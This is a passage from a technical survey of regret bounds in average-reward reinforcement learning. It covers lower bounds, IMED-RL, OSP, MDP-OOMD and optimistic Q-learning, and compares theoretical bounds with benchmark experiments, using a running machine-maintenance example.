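The square in span² · S³A is also unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove this with two environments that differ in a single transition. In state 1, the learner can stay and earn 1/2, or try to leave, which earns nothing and succeeds with probability 1/B. In state 2, staying earns 1. The learner then remains in state 2 in the first environment, where it can earn 1 forever, but returns to state 1 immediately in the second.

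The first environment has a bias span of B, because reaching state 2 takes B attempts on average. The second has a span of only 1/2. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in must reach state 2 to find out. If it makes too few attempts, it loses 1/2 per step in the first environment, but making enough attempts means losing 1/2 on each one in the second, which adds up to order B for no benefit.

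Suppose an algorithm had a regret bound with an additional term that grew like span^α, with α below 2, and let B be a large multiple of √T. In the first environment, the bound grows like T^(3/4) + T^(α/2), which is well below T/4 for large T, so the learner has to find state 2. The search then adds regret of order B in the second environment, which exceeds the bound there. If α is 2, there is no contradiction, because B² exceeds T and the bound for the first environment is trivial.

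A learner given an upper bound of 1/2 on the span could skip the search. In practice, a designer would have to supply that bound and be able to vouch that no state is worth much more than another. If the designer is wrong and the learner is in the first environment, it may never search for state 2, in which case its regret grows in proportion to T.

Not knowing the span makes learning harder because the learner has to travel to the states it wants to learn about. Zamir and colleagues point out that with a simulator that can sample any action in any state, knowing the span does not improve the rate at which a learner can find a good policy. Without a simulator, not knowing the span can also make regret grow faster with T. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies bandits whose arms have hidden internal states. A learner that must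 do well in all of these bandits has regret that grows faster than log T, but one that knows an upper bound on the bias spans of the arms can achieve order log T.

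## Rates that depend on ergodicity

The algorithms in the last section are designed for the worst environment in a class. In one fixed environment, regret can grow as slowly as log T. For strictly ergodic environments, a 1997 theorem gives the smallest multiple of log T that any learner can achieve without specialising in a few environments.

### What ergodicity removes from the problem

In a communicating MDP, a learner must try out actions and also reach the states where it can try them. In a strictly ergodic MDP, every policy keeps visiting every state, so the learner only has to decide how often to try each action in each state. The machine, for example, spends at least half its time working and at least 1/11 of it broken under every policy, so a million steps include at least about 90,000 visits to each state.

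Ergodicity also makes it easier to recognise an optimal policy. Let π be the policy in use, with gain g and bias h, and let π′ be any other policy. If μ′(s) is the long-run share of time that π′ spends in state s, then

gain of π′ − gain of π = Σ μ′(s) [ r(s, π′(s)) + Σ p(s′ | s, π′(s)) h(s′) − g − h(s) ].

The bracketed term is the benefit of following π′ for one step in state s and π afterwards. If changing the action in any single state brings no benefit, changing it in several states brings none either. With 30 states and two actions in each, a learner therefore has to check 30 alternative actions instead of about a billion policies. To do this it needs the bias h of every state, which in an ergodic MDP it can estimate from the data it collects by running π. In an MDP that is only communicating, π may never visit some states, and their bias then depends on actions that the learner has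 hardly tried.

A learner can also measure the gain of any policy from one long run from any starting state. The bounds that contain a mixing time rely on this.

### The smallest multiple of log T

Boone and Maillard trace the first lower bound of this kind to Agrawal and colleagues in 1988, who treated each policy as a bandit arm and tried them in turn. In *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (1997), Burnetas and Katehakis worked with state-action pairs, which are far fewer than policies. Their lower bound applies to consistent learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every MDP of the class. Without such a condition the bound would fail, because an operator who is careful out of habit has almost no regret on the original machine, even though the same habit leads to linear regret on others.

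The argument compares the true machine with an alternative that differs only in the probability that a fast step breaks it. If that probability is 0.065, always going fast on the alternative machine earns as much as being careful, since 0.9 × 0.1/0.165 = 0.545. If it is slightly lower, going fast is better. A consistent learner on the true machine must therefore collect enough evidence to rule out this alternative.

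Boone and Maillard measure the evidence with an inequality that holds for any positive quantity U computed from the history:

E[ Σ N(s, a) KL(s, a) ] ≥ E[log U] − log E′[U].

E is the expectation in the true MDP and E′ the expectation in the rival. N(s, a) counts the tries of action a in state s. KL(s, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the outcome of one try is in the true MDP than in the rival. The two machines differ only in fast steps, so the left-hand side is the expected number of fast steps times

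0.1 log(0.1/0.065) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.935) = 0.0087.

Now let U be one plus the number of careful steps. A consistent learner on the true machine is careful on nearly every working step, so log U is close to log T. On the rival machine, careful steps are mistakes, so their expected number grows more slowly than any power of T, and its logarithm is negligible next to log T. The expected number of fast steps is therefore at least about log T / 0.0087, or 114 log T. Each one has a Bellman gap of 0.191, which gives

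regret after T steps ≥ 21.8 log T, approximately, for large T.

About 263 fast steps make the rival machine ten times less plausible. The learner has to reduce that plausibility to about 1/T because wrongly abandoning fast on the rival machine adds regret proportional to T.

In a general ergodic MDP, the constant is the sum of Δ(s, a)/K(s, a) over suboptimal state-action pairs. K(s, a) is the smallest divergence between the action's actual rewards and transitions and any others that would make it optimal, with the gain g* and the bias h held fixed. Both can be held fixed because the optimal policy visits every state and keeps supplying data about them.

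Some pairs drop out of the sum. Suppose the machine had an economy mode with a known reward of 0.5. Even if that mode never caused a breakdown, it would earn less than 0.545 a step. No transition law could make it optimal, so a learner doesn't need log T tries to reject it. Pesquerel and Maillard (2022), in *IMED-RL*, call the remaining pairs critical.

The figure of 21.8 also depends on the operator knowing the rewards. If a fast step gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the operator did not know that probability, the rival could combine a slightly higher reward with a slightly lower risk. The combination that minimizes K lowers it to 0.0083 and raises the constant to 23.

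The constant grows when a harmful action is nearly as good as the best one. If the fast action broke the machine 7% of the time instead of 10%, its gap would fall to 0.027 and K would fall to 0.0002, so the constant would rise to 136. At a million steps, the formula then gives 69,000 fast steps instead of 1,600. Regret rises from about 300 to 1,900, while the expected number of extra breakdowns rises from about 140 to 4,100. As the gap between two actions shrinks, a consistent learner has to take the worse one more often, and the lost reward increasingly understates the damage.

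### How IMED-RL attains the bound

The index policies of Burnetas and Katehakis match their lower bound, but Pesquerel and Maillard say these policies need a forcing mechanism early on. IMED-RL uses a different index, taken from the bandit algorithm Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence.

IMED-RL keeps the observed frequencies of rewards and transitions. At each step, it first selects the actions it has tried often enough to trust. An action qualifies if its count is at least the squared logarithm of the count for the most-tried action in the same state. If the algorithm has tried careful 900,000 times, fast needs 188 tries to qualify. It then runs ordinary value iteration on the estimated MDP with only these actions to estimate the gain and the bias.

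Next, it computes an index for every action in the current state, including those that did not qualify:

index(a) = N(s, a) · K̂(s, a) + log N(s, a).

K̂ is the estimated divergence between an action's record and the nearest law under which that action would match the one that currently looks best. The algorithm takes the action with the lowest index. For the action that looks best, K̂ is zero and the index is log N. For any other action, exp(−N K̂) is roughly the probability that the action is optimal despite its record, and the algorithm keeps the action's share of tries from falling below that probability.

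After a million steps on the machine, log N for careful is about 13.7. If the estimates are accurate, fast reaches the same index at about 800 tries, since 800 × 0.0087 + log 800 = 13.7. By then the operator has lost about 150 in reward and caused about 70 extra breakdowns. The lost reward is half of what 21.8 log T gives, because the log N term is still a large part of the index. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* also reports experiments in which asymptotically optimal algorithms stay below the asymptotic limit at every horizon tested.

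The rule also lets the operator recover from early bad luck. Suppose that five of the first ten fast steps break the machine and that all other estimates are accurate. Then K̂ is 0.71 and the index is 9.4, so the operator does not try fast again until the number of careful steps reaches about 12,000.

Pesquerel and Maillard prove that the expected regret of IMED-RL in an ergodic MDP is at most

[ Σ Δ(s, a)/K(s, a) ] log T + a remainder of order (log T)^(10/11),

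where the sum runs over critical pairs. The leading term is exactly the lower bound. Unlike UCRL2, the algorithm needs no confidence parameter, although it does need an upper limit on the rewards. One step takes at most on the order of S²A operations for each round of value iteration. For comparison, the coefficient of log T in the bound that Jaksch and colleagues print for UCRL2 is 34²D²S²A/η, where η is the gap of 0.095 between the two gains. On the machine that is about 9.7 million. (Pesquerel and Maillard quote the bound with 34 in place of 34², which would make it about 285,000.)

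The remainder matters at realistic horizons, because log T is only 1.27 times (log T)^(10/11) at a million steps. Pesquerel and Maillard give no explicit constants for the remainder. They note that it becomes a constant if the rewards also have a known lower limit, but that constant comes from limits of convergent series and is hard to express in terms of the MDP. The theorem therefore establishes how regret grows in the long run but gives no usable number for the first million steps.

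### When the learner has to pay for travel

The machine with a perfectly safe careful mode is communicating but not ergodic. Its optimal gain is 0.6, a breakdown loses 6 units of reward, and a fast step has a gap of 0.3. Going fast is the better policy if a repair is more than twice as likely to succeed as a fast step is to cause a breakdown. But an operator who is always careful learns nothing about repairs, and has to break the machine to find out how well they work.

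Boone and Maillard's lower bound for communicating MDPs includes this cost. It is K(M) log T, where K(M) is the smallest possible value of

Σ μ(s, a) Δ(s, a)

over visit rates μ that meet two conditions. The rates must balance, so that the process enters each state as often as it leaves. They must also provide enough evidence, Σ μ(s, a) KL(s, a) ≥ 1, against every confusing MDP. A confusing MDP agrees with the true one wherever an optimal policy keeps returning, yet has different optimal policies.

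On the safe machine, a fast step is as likely to cause a breakdown as a repair attempt is to succeed, so each fast step leads to one repair attempt on average. The most confusing rival changes both probabilities slightly, to 6.6% for a breakdown and 13.2% for a successful repair. One fast step and one repair attempt together provide 0.013 of evidence against this rival, so K(M) is 0.3/0.013, or about 23. Over a million steps, this amounts to about 1,060 fast steps and 106 breakdowns, while an informed operator would cause none.

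Ignoring the balance condition would give a constant of 14.5. Repairing is the only action available when the machine is broken, so repair attempts have no Bellman gap, and the calculation could include any number of them without adding regret. In Boone and Maillard's two-state example, leaving out the condition lowers the constant from about 2.6 to 1.4.

The lower bound also implies what Boone and Maillard call co-exploration. Suppose two machines at opposite ends of a site are equally good, and the operator spends nearly all the time at one of them. The operator must still rule out alternative MDPs in which the other machine is slightly better. The smaller the difference, the more visits to the other machine this takes, so the number of those visits must eventually exceed every multiple of log T.

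The constant is much harder to compute than in the ergodic case, where each K(s, a) can be found by solving a small convex problem. Boone and Maillard prove that computing K(M) is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which places it at least one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking whether given visit rates provide enough evidence is coNP-hard.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, nevertheless gives an algorithm that attains the bound, with expected regret of K(M) log T plus a term that grows more slowly than log T. The algorithm switches between three modes. In exploration, it follows a policy chosen for the evidence it yields per unit of reward lost. In co-exploration, it revisits the regions that look optimal, which adds total regret that is small compared with log T. The rest of the time, it exploits what it knows.

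K(M) is hard to estimate from data because, as Boone shows, it is a discontinuous function of the MDP. In the machine example, if careful operation causes a breakdown once in a billion steps, the MDP is ergodic, data on repairs eventually arrive without deliberate exploration, and the constant is 14.5. If careful operation never causes a breakdown, the constant jumps to 23. No realistic amount of data can distinguish these two machines, so Boone's algorithm uses a regularised version of K(M). The smaller constant is also of little use in practice, since a careful operator would wait a billion steps on average for the first data on repairs.

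Pesquerel and Maillard point out that one can make any communicating MDP ergodic by mixing in a random action with small probability ε. With ε = 0.001, the random actions would make an operator of the safe machine go fast once in 2,000 working steps and break the machine once in 20,000. Theorems for ergodic MDPs would then apply, but only because of these deliberate mistakes, which would lose the operator 0.00015 a step forever compared with the original optimum.

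### Mixing times and √T bounds

The logarithmic bounds depend on gaps that a learner doesn't know in advance. Ergodicity also leads to bounds of order √T that don't depend on these gaps and that use the mixing time instead of the diameter or the span.

Ortner (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, treats each policy as a bandit arm and estimates its gain directly. Successive rewards in a run depend on one another, which makes their average less reliable than an average of independent observations. Ortner uses a concentration inequality for Markov chains, according to which the average over n steps of a policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

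√( 9 t_mix log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the policy's gain, where t_mix is the mixing time. For independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same expression without the factor 9 t_mix, so a run of n steps is worth n/(9 t_mix) independent observations.

Ortner's mixing time is shorter than the one Wei and colleagues use, because Ortner allows the sum of absolute differences in probability to reach 1/2 instead of 1/4. For the machine, it is 12 steps instead of 18. With a mixing time of 12 steps, one independent observation takes 108 steps, and measuring a gain to within 0.048 (half the difference between careful and fast) takes about 87,000 steps at δ = 0.05.

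The algorithm, OSP (Optimistic Sample Path), builds an artificial run of each policy from its records, so it doesn't need a separate real run for each one. Starting in some state, it finds the first unused record of the policy's action there, moves to the next state in that record, and repeats this until it reaches a state with no such record left. The Markov property makes this run equivalent to a real one. OSP then follows the policy with the highest upper confidence bound on its gain, usually for as many steps as that policy's artificial run contained.

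With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

4 log(8T²/δ) √( t_mix S A T ).

OSP avoids UCRL2's extra factor of √S because it estimates one number per policy instead of a full set of transition probabilities. But its bound holds only after a long burn-in. The burn-in grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest long-run share of time that a policy spends in any state it keeps visiting. On the machine, that share is 1/11, and the burn-in is about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps. OSP also must loop over all A^S policies, which Ortner acknowledges makes it impractical.

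It also needs an upper bound on the mixing time. Ortner suggests using log T as a guess, which adds a constant to the regret that is exponential in the mixing time. On the machine, log T passes 12 after about 160,000 steps, but with a mixing time of 100, it would take about 10⁴³ steps to pass 100. A learner cannot replace knowledge of the bound with short trials. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* describes an arm with a gain of 2/3 that a learner can measure only by playing the arm more than n times in a row, where n can be any number.

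### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Practical systems rarely compare whole policies or plan in an estimated model. A policy-gradient method changes the action probabilities of one policy in small steps that raise its gain. If the operator of the original machine goes fast with probability x on each working step, the gain is

g(x) = (0.06 + 0.03x) / (0.11 + 0.09x),

and its slope is negative everywhere, so each update lowers x. With the common softmax parametrisation, x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the method adjusts θ. The slope with respect to θ contains a factor of x(1 − x), so progress slows down as x approaches zero. For exact gradients and a step size η, the shortfall in gain after k updates is about 1/(ηk).

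This rate describes the policy after k updates. A bound on the reward lost during learning must also count the steps spent on each update, because a real learner has to run its policy to estimate the gradient. If each update takes B steps, the learner loses about (B/η) log K over K updates, plus any loss from errors in the estimated gradients.

Ergodicity matters because the gradient weights each state by the time the current policy spends there. Suppose the machine with the safe careful mode had two repair methods. An operator who is always careful would never use either, so the gradient for the choice between them would be zero, however bad the current choice was. In an ergodic MDP, the hitting time limits how small these weights can get.

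An actor-critic method has an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates how good the actor's actions are. MDP-OOMD, by Wei and colleagues, has a similar structure and a regret bound. It runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state, and the action probabilities of these algorithms together form the policy. After each episode, it estimates the value of each action in a state by adding up the rewards in windows that begin in that state. It divides each sum by the probability of the action taken, so that rare actions count for more, and leaves gaps between the windows to make them nearly independent. The bandit algorithms then update their probabilities, never changing any of them by a large factor at once.

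For a million steps on the machine, each window is about 1,430 steps long. The careful policy earns about 780 in that time, with a standard deviation of 27, and one fast step at the start changes the expected total by 0.19. Averages over many windows can still reveal the difference, but the noise helps to explain why the bound has a high power of the mixing time. Expected regret is of order

√( t_mix³ ρ A T ),

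up to logarithms. The factor ρ is the largest value, over all policies, of the sum over states of the optimal policy's share of time divided by the policy's own share. It lies between S and the hitting time t_hit, and on the machine it is 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then 153√T, compared with 7√T for OSP.

Wei and colleagues compare MDP-OOMD with Politex, a slightly earlier policy-optimisation algorithm designed for function approximation. They calculate that Politex's regret bound in a tabular ergodic MDP is of order t_mix³ t_hit √(SA) T^(3/4). At a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32 times √T, and the Politex bound also has larger constants.

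### Q-learning for average reward

Q-learning is harder to adapt to average reward because its estimates can grow without limit without discounting. Adding random exploration to the ordinary algorithm does not solve this in general. Wei and colleagues cite a result that the regret can then be exponential in some parameters of the MDP.

Their alternative, Optimistic Q-learning, uses a discount factor γ = 1 − 1/H and adds a bonus to each update that shrinks with the number of tries. Its step size after n tries is (H + 1)/(H + n), nearly the same as the rescaled linear schedule that avoids exponentially slow convergence. Discounting adds regret of order span · T/H, and learning the discounted values adds order span · √(HSAT). Setting H to about T^(1/3) balances the two in T and gives regret of order

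span · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

with high probability. This algorithm needs only a weakly communicating MDP, but it does need an upper bound on the span.

The choice of H can make the algorithm aim for the wrong policy. On the machine, fast is the better action in the discounted problem if γ is below 0.935, which corresponds to an H of about 15. With δ = 0.05, Wei and colleagues' formula for H gives values below 15 for every T up to about 240,000. If an operator follows the formula for a shorter run, the algorithm would therefore aim to run the machine fast. The theorem still holds, because its bound at these values of T is large enough to cover the loss.

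Other results bound only the number of samples needed to find a good policy. Ortner discusses one such method, published by Wang in 2017, as do Wei and colleagues. It uses a simulator that can sample any action in any state to find a policy whose gain is within ε of optimal. It needs on the order of t_mix² τ² SA/ε² samples, where τ measures how far the policies' long-run shares of time in each state can differ. All orders in the table omit logarithms.

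| Method | What the result limits | Conditions | Reward while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSP | regret, order √(t_mix SAT) | ergodic, mixing time known | bounded with high probability |
| Politex | regret, order T^(3/4) | ergodic | bounded |
| MDP-OOMD | regret, order √(t_mix³ ρAT) | ergodic, mixing and hitting times known | bounded in expectation |
| Optimistic Q-learning | regret, order T^(2/3) | weakly communicating, span known | bounded with high probability |
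| Exact policy gradient on the machine | shortfall of the policy after k updates, 1/(ηk) | exact gradients | not bounded without a count of steps |
| Wang's method | samples needed for a policy within ε | ergodic, simulator | not bounded |

The hitting time can be much longer than the mixing time when failures are rare. If careful operation broke the machine once in a million steps, the mixing time in Wei and colleagues' sense would be only 20, because repairs would still take about ten steps, but the hitting time would be about 100,000. MDP-OOMD keeps each policy for a number of steps on the order of their product, so it would follow a policy for about two million steps before changing it, however badly that policy performed.

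## How large the bounds are and what experiments show

The theorems so far mostly describe how fast regret grows, but someone deciding whether to let a learner run needs an actual number. The UCRL2 bound gives one when the diameter and size of the environment are known.

### UCRL2's bound on the machine

The machine has D = 10 and two states, and the formula counts two actions. With δ = 0.05, Theorem 2 of Jaksch and colleagues becomes

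regret after T steps ≤ 680 √( 2T log(20T) ).

At one million steps, which take 11.6 days at one step per second, the right-hand side is 3.9 million. The bound holds but gives no information, because a learner whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 1 per step, or 1 million in total. On this machine it cannot lose more than 0.545 per step, and an operator who always goes fast loses only 0.095. The table shows how long the bound, divided by the number of steps, takes to fall below each of these levels.

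| Average regret per step | Steps until the bound is lower | At one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible to exceed) | 18 million | 7 months |
| 0.545 (no reward at all) | 65 million | 2 years |
| 0.095 (always fast) | 2.5 billion | 79 years |
| 0.01 | 270 billion | 8,600 years |

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner that learns nothing during the first 79 years. Corollary 3 is somewhat less precise, but its formula doesn't have T on both sides. It requires 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps, or about 17,000 years, for an average regret of 0.01.

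The asymptotic formula for the best possible learner's regret, 21.8 log T, gives about 300 at T = 1 million steps, which is about 1/13,000 of 3.9 million. Neither number is an estimate of UCRL2's actual regret.

Rounding accounts for part of the excess in the 3.9 million figure. Adding up the separate terms of the proof for this machine, without first combining them into one formula, gives 1.25 million, which is still more than the number of steps. The rest of the excess comes mainly from the proof's worst-case treatment of transition errors.

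The smaller number is accurate only in the limit and only for algorithms designed to attain it, and UCRL2 is not one of them.

UCRL2 falls somewhere in between, according to a rough calculation that assumes its estimates are always accurate, so that only the confidence radii matter. After about 120,000 fast steps and 300,000 careful ones, fast and careful operation both have an optimistic gain of about 0.61. Before that point UCRL2 keeps returning to the fast action, and the doubling rule may let the last fast episode continue until there have been 240,000 fast steps. A million steps would then include between 110,000 and 240,000 fast ones, with a regret of roughly 20,000 to 46,000. That is a quarter to a half of the regret from always going fast. The machine would also break down two to three times as often as under careful operation.

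### UCRL2, UCRL3 and posterior sampling

RiverSwim, the most common test environment for these algorithms, is a chain of states along a river. The downstream end gives a small reward and is easy to reach. The upstream end gives a much larger reward, but attempts to swim upstream often fail, so a learner that gives up early settles for the small reward. With six states, the diameter is 14.7 and the UCRL2 bound stays above T for about 410 million steps. With 100 states, these figures rise to 328 and about 9 × 10¹³ steps.

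In experiments, learners need far less time than the bounds suggest. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) introduced Colosseum, a benchmark with twenty environments in each of four settings. Two of the settings, one ergodic and one communicating, are continuing tasks without resets. Each algorithm ran for 500,000 steps with 20 random seeds. The table shows regret per step on a normalised scale, where lower is better and the worst scores are close to 1. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) plans with MDPs drawn at random from those the data make probable, instead of with the most favourable one.

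| Continuing environments | Q-learning | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, three ergodic versions | 0.71 to 0.90 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| RiverSwim, two communicating versions | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| DeepSea, three communicating versions | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| average of all 20 ergodic environments | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| average of all 20 communicating environments | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

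UCRL2 and PSRL had almost no regret on RiverSwim after 500,000 steps, a horizon at which the theorem gives no useful bound. All three algorithms did badly on DeepSea, a family of environments designed to make exploration hard. A user could not have predicted this difference from the theorem and the horizon alone.

Conserva and Rauber tuned every algorithm's settings by random search beforehand, so the averages show how tuned versions perform. They also stopped each algorithm's learning after ten minutes of computing time and let it continue with its last best policy. The version of PSRL with worst-case guarantees for continuing tasks is slow and often reached this limit before a quarter of the steps were over. Its average of 0.59 therefore reflects computing speed as much as exploration.

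The benchmark also gives mixed evidence on whether ergodic environments are easier. Most standard environments are only communicating, so Conserva and Rauber made them ergodic by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. UCRL2 and PSRL had lower average regret in the ergodic setting, but Q-learning had more than twice as much. Conserva and Rauber attribute Q-learning's higher regret to the random actions, because a very bad one distorts the learner's estimate, which then takes many samples to correct. The two settings use different selections of environments, so the averages are not a controlled comparison.

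Bourel and colleagues tested whether UCRL2's weak performance comes from optimism itself or from loose confidence sets. Their algorithm, UCRL3, keeps the optimism but uses tighter intervals for each transition probability and limits which next states the planner may assign probability to. It starts with the next states it has observed, plus the most valuable state, and adds others only while the excluded states could still affect the result.

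UCRL3 had lower regret than UCRL2, KL-UCRL and UCRL2B on RiverSwim with 6 and 25 states, averaged over 50 runs, and on two grid worlds and a random MDP with 100 states and three actions. Its burn-in was an order of magnitude shorter than UCRL2's. Tighter intervals alone did not account for UCRL3's advantage, since UCRL2B also uses variance-based intervals and did worse.

None of these algorithms is told in advance which transitions are possible in a grid. Bourel and colleagues point out that a grid world with 55 states and four actions therefore has about 12,100 unknown transition probabilities for them to estimate, and the random MDP has 30,000. An engineer who can rule out most transitions in advance has a much easier problem than the one in the theorem.

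### Learners that stay below the asymptotic curve

The asymptotic formula can also overestimate the regret of good algorithms for a long time. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* measures this on the four-state maintenance problem from Hillier and Lieberman, in 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps. Doing nothing when the machine shows major deterioration is the only mistake in this problem that an algorithm must try a logarithmic number of times. UCRL2's regret was 83 times the asymptotic limit, while IMED-RL's was about 0.8 times the limit and PSRL's was 0.42 times. The last two stayed below the limit throughout.

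The results violate no theorem, because the limit applies only as T goes to infinity. The study also splits the difference between measured regret and the limit into the measurable amounts lost or gained at each step of the lower-bound proof. The calculation starts from the learner's total evidence against a rival MDP, which later steps of the proof replace with simpler quantities.

The proof first reduces the history to a single statistic, the share of visits to the badly deteriorated machine on which the learner does nothing. This discards some of the evidence that the learner incurred regret to collect. The discarded evidence adds 0.60 times the limit to the excess regret for IMED-RL and 0.34 times for PSRL. For UCRL2, it adds 86 times the limit, slightly more than the entire excess, because other terms are negative. Trying actions that no transition law could make optimal adds another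 0.10 times the limit for IMED-RL and almost nothing for PSRL.

The largest correction is negative. The proof assumes that a consistent learner would almost never choose wrongly on the rival machine either, which is far from true at 100,000 steps. On a rival where doing nothing is slightly better, IMED-RL still orders an overhaul on 23% of the relevant visits and PSRL on 30%. A learner that is allowed to err this often needs much less evidence, which subtracts 0.93 of the limit for IMED-RL and 0.95 for PSRL. Two small terms make up the rest. Low regret on the true machine therefore comes with frequent errors on a similar one, although each of those errors loses little reward because the two actions are nearly equally good there.

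The study's second example shows why we shouldn't read too much into regret that falls below the curve. It uses Rust's model of when to replace city bus engines, with costs and wear estimated from a real fleet. Mileage is divided into 18 bins of 25,000 miles, and replacement is compulsory in the last bin. The best policy replaces an engine once it reaches 375,000 miles. The study adds a small chance of sudden wear to make the model ergodic. IMED-RL reached the optimal threshold by the end of all 500 runs of a million steps, and its regret was 0.28 times the limit.

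PSRL and UCRL2 never replaced an engine before they had to. At one million steps, their regret was about 132, which is 4.87 times the logarithmic limit, while IMED-RL's was 7.6. But at 100,000 steps both were below the limit, which their policy exceeds only after 180,000 steps. A policy that never learns and always replaces the engine one bin too late stays below the limit for 790,000 steps. When mistakes add little regret per step, regret that grows linearly can stay below a logarithmic limit for a long time.

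The two algorithms fail for different reasons. UCRL2's confidence radii are so wide that keeping the engine looks better until about a billion steps have passed. PSRL starts with a prior under which a new engine is equally likely to land in any of the 18 mileage bins. Each time the algorithm plans, the chance that a draw from this prior makes replacement look attractive is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁸, so it never tries an early replacement and the belief never changes. With a weaker prior, most runs tried an early replacement at least once, but regret hardly fell.

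PSRL beat UCRL2 by a factor of about 200 on one maintenance problem and tied with it on another. Rankings from a single environment, including the many based on RiverSwim, are weak evidence of how algorithms will rank in a new one.

### A queue with an enormous diameter

Some environments have a diameter so large that the UCRL2 bound seems to rule out learning. Queues are the standard example, because a well-run queue almost never fills up. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* studies a processor whose jobs leave if they wait too long. The learner sets the processor's speed to balance energy use against lost jobs. With S possible queue lengths, the diameter grows roughly like S to the power S.

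Suppose there is room for nine jobs, the processor has only the speeds 0 and 1, and new jobs arrive at an empty queue at the same rate at which a single waiting job gives up. As in the paper's model, the arrival rate falls as the queue grows. Even with the processor off, the queue contains 0.9 jobs on average and is full one step in a billion. Leaving the processor off is the quickest way to fill an empty queue, and this takes about 1.2 billion steps on average. With that diameter, the regret bound in Theorem 2 exceeds T for about the first 2 × 10²⁵ steps.

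But long queues hardly affect the regret, because they are rare. Whatever speeds the learner chooses, five or more jobs are waiting in fewer than 900 of a million steps.

Instead of assuming equal visits to all states, the paper's proof weights each state by how often the learner visits it. It also replaces the diameter with the difference in bias between neighbouring queue lengths, which grows only like the logarithm of the length. For a slightly modified UCRL2, the leading term of expected regret is

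19 √( E₂ A T log(2AT) ),

where E₂ depends on arrival rates, patience and costs, but has an upper bound that does not contain S or D. A buffer for a thousand jobs would not make this term larger than a buffer for nine. The bias span alone would not have achieved this, since it still grows in proportion to S.

The modified algorithm is given the possible transitions in advance, so it rules out a jump from an empty queue to a full one. The theorem also has a second term, which grows only like T^(1/4) but contains high powers of the diameter. For the nine-job queue, this term alone exceeds T until more than 10⁶⁷ steps have passed, so the refined theorem gives a worse numerical bound than the one it improves on. The proof is still useful because it shows why a huge diameter need not matter, but there are no experiments to measure how small the regret actually is.

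### Do hardness measures predict difficulty?

Even if the constants are useless, the quantities in the bounds might still rank environments correctly, which would let a designer compare a new environment with familiar ones. Conserva and Rauber tested three quantities that can be computed efficiently. The diameter measures how hard it is to reach states. The environmental value norm is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value under the optimal policy, and measures how noisy the estimates are. The third quantity is the sum of one divided by the gap, taken over all suboptimal actions. For the machine, the three values are 10, 1.6 and 5.2.

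In a simple grid world, Conserva and Rauber found that the diameter and the value norm reflected different parts of the difficulty, and neither reflected all of it. They varied the grid world and compared each measure with the regret of a near-optimal learner tuned to each version, using 12 seeds. When random actions became more frequent, the diameter rose much faster than regret, because reaching a chosen state became harder but choosing well mattered less. When the grid grew, the diameter rose roughly in proportion to the number of states, and regret rose faster still. The value norm fell with more randomness and grew only slowly with the size of the grid.

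Across the ergodic benchmark environments, UCRL2's regret tended to be higher where both the diameter and the value norm were high. Conserva and Rauber also tested neural networks, giving them a distinct vector for each state, such as its coordinates in the grid. The best of these learners was the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of values with a network. Its regret depended mainly on the diameter, and Conserva and Rauber concluded that the measures also apply to learners without tables.

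Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan introduced the effective horizon in 2023 to explain why deep reinforcement learning often succeeds in environments where worst-case theory predicts failure. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps a planner must look ahead to find a good action if it assumes random play afterwards.

Three years after Colosseum, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) tested the effective horizon, the gaps and the diameter more broadly in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained DQN on small grid worlds with fewer than 100 states and on versions of the video games Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. Training lasted 50,000 steps in the small environments and 600,000 in the large ones, with five seeds each. In every environment, the network received either an image or a vector that described the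 state completely. The underlying MDP was the same in both cases, so every classical hardness measure was too.

Regret still differed between images and vectors. Images made the simple grid worlds harder and the two video games easier. A linear model that predicted regret from the three measures, along with the types of environment and observation, explained only 9% of the variation. Separate models explained 60% for vectors and 30% for images. This also helps explain the more hopeful result from 2022, which used vectors.

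The overall fit is poor partly because the model has one coefficient for images, which cannot represent an effect that is positive in some environments and negative in others. Separate models for each type of environment did better, explaining 96% of the variation in the icy grid world Frozen Lake, 92% in Breakout, 67% in Freeway and 42% in the simple grids. But those models have five coefficients each, and different measures mattered in each of them. In Freeway, only the type of observation was statistically significant.

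The result doesn't seem peculiar to DQN, since regret under PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, had a correlation of 0.81 with regret under DQN. A plausible explanation is that networks can apply what they learn in one state to others. A tabular learner has to visit each state to learn about it, which is why S and D appear in the bounds, but a network that learns to avoid a car in one lane of Freeway can do the same in the other lanes. In the experiments, tabular Q-learning did better than DQN in the small environments but failed to solve Breakout in the time available.

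Theorists have defined measures for learners that generalise in this way, but they are hard to use. One, the eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function's value at each input can't be predicted from its values at the earlier ones. Conserva and colleagues note that it can be exponentially large even for a shallow network, so by this measure nearly every environment of interest would be too hard to learn. Another, the decision-estimation coefficient, may be finite but takes too much computation to calculate.

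## Environments with irreversible mistakes

Every environment in those experiments either let the learner recover from its mistakes or restarted after a while. The UCRL2 theorem similarly assumes a finite diameter, which means that some policy leads back from every state, though the way back may be long.

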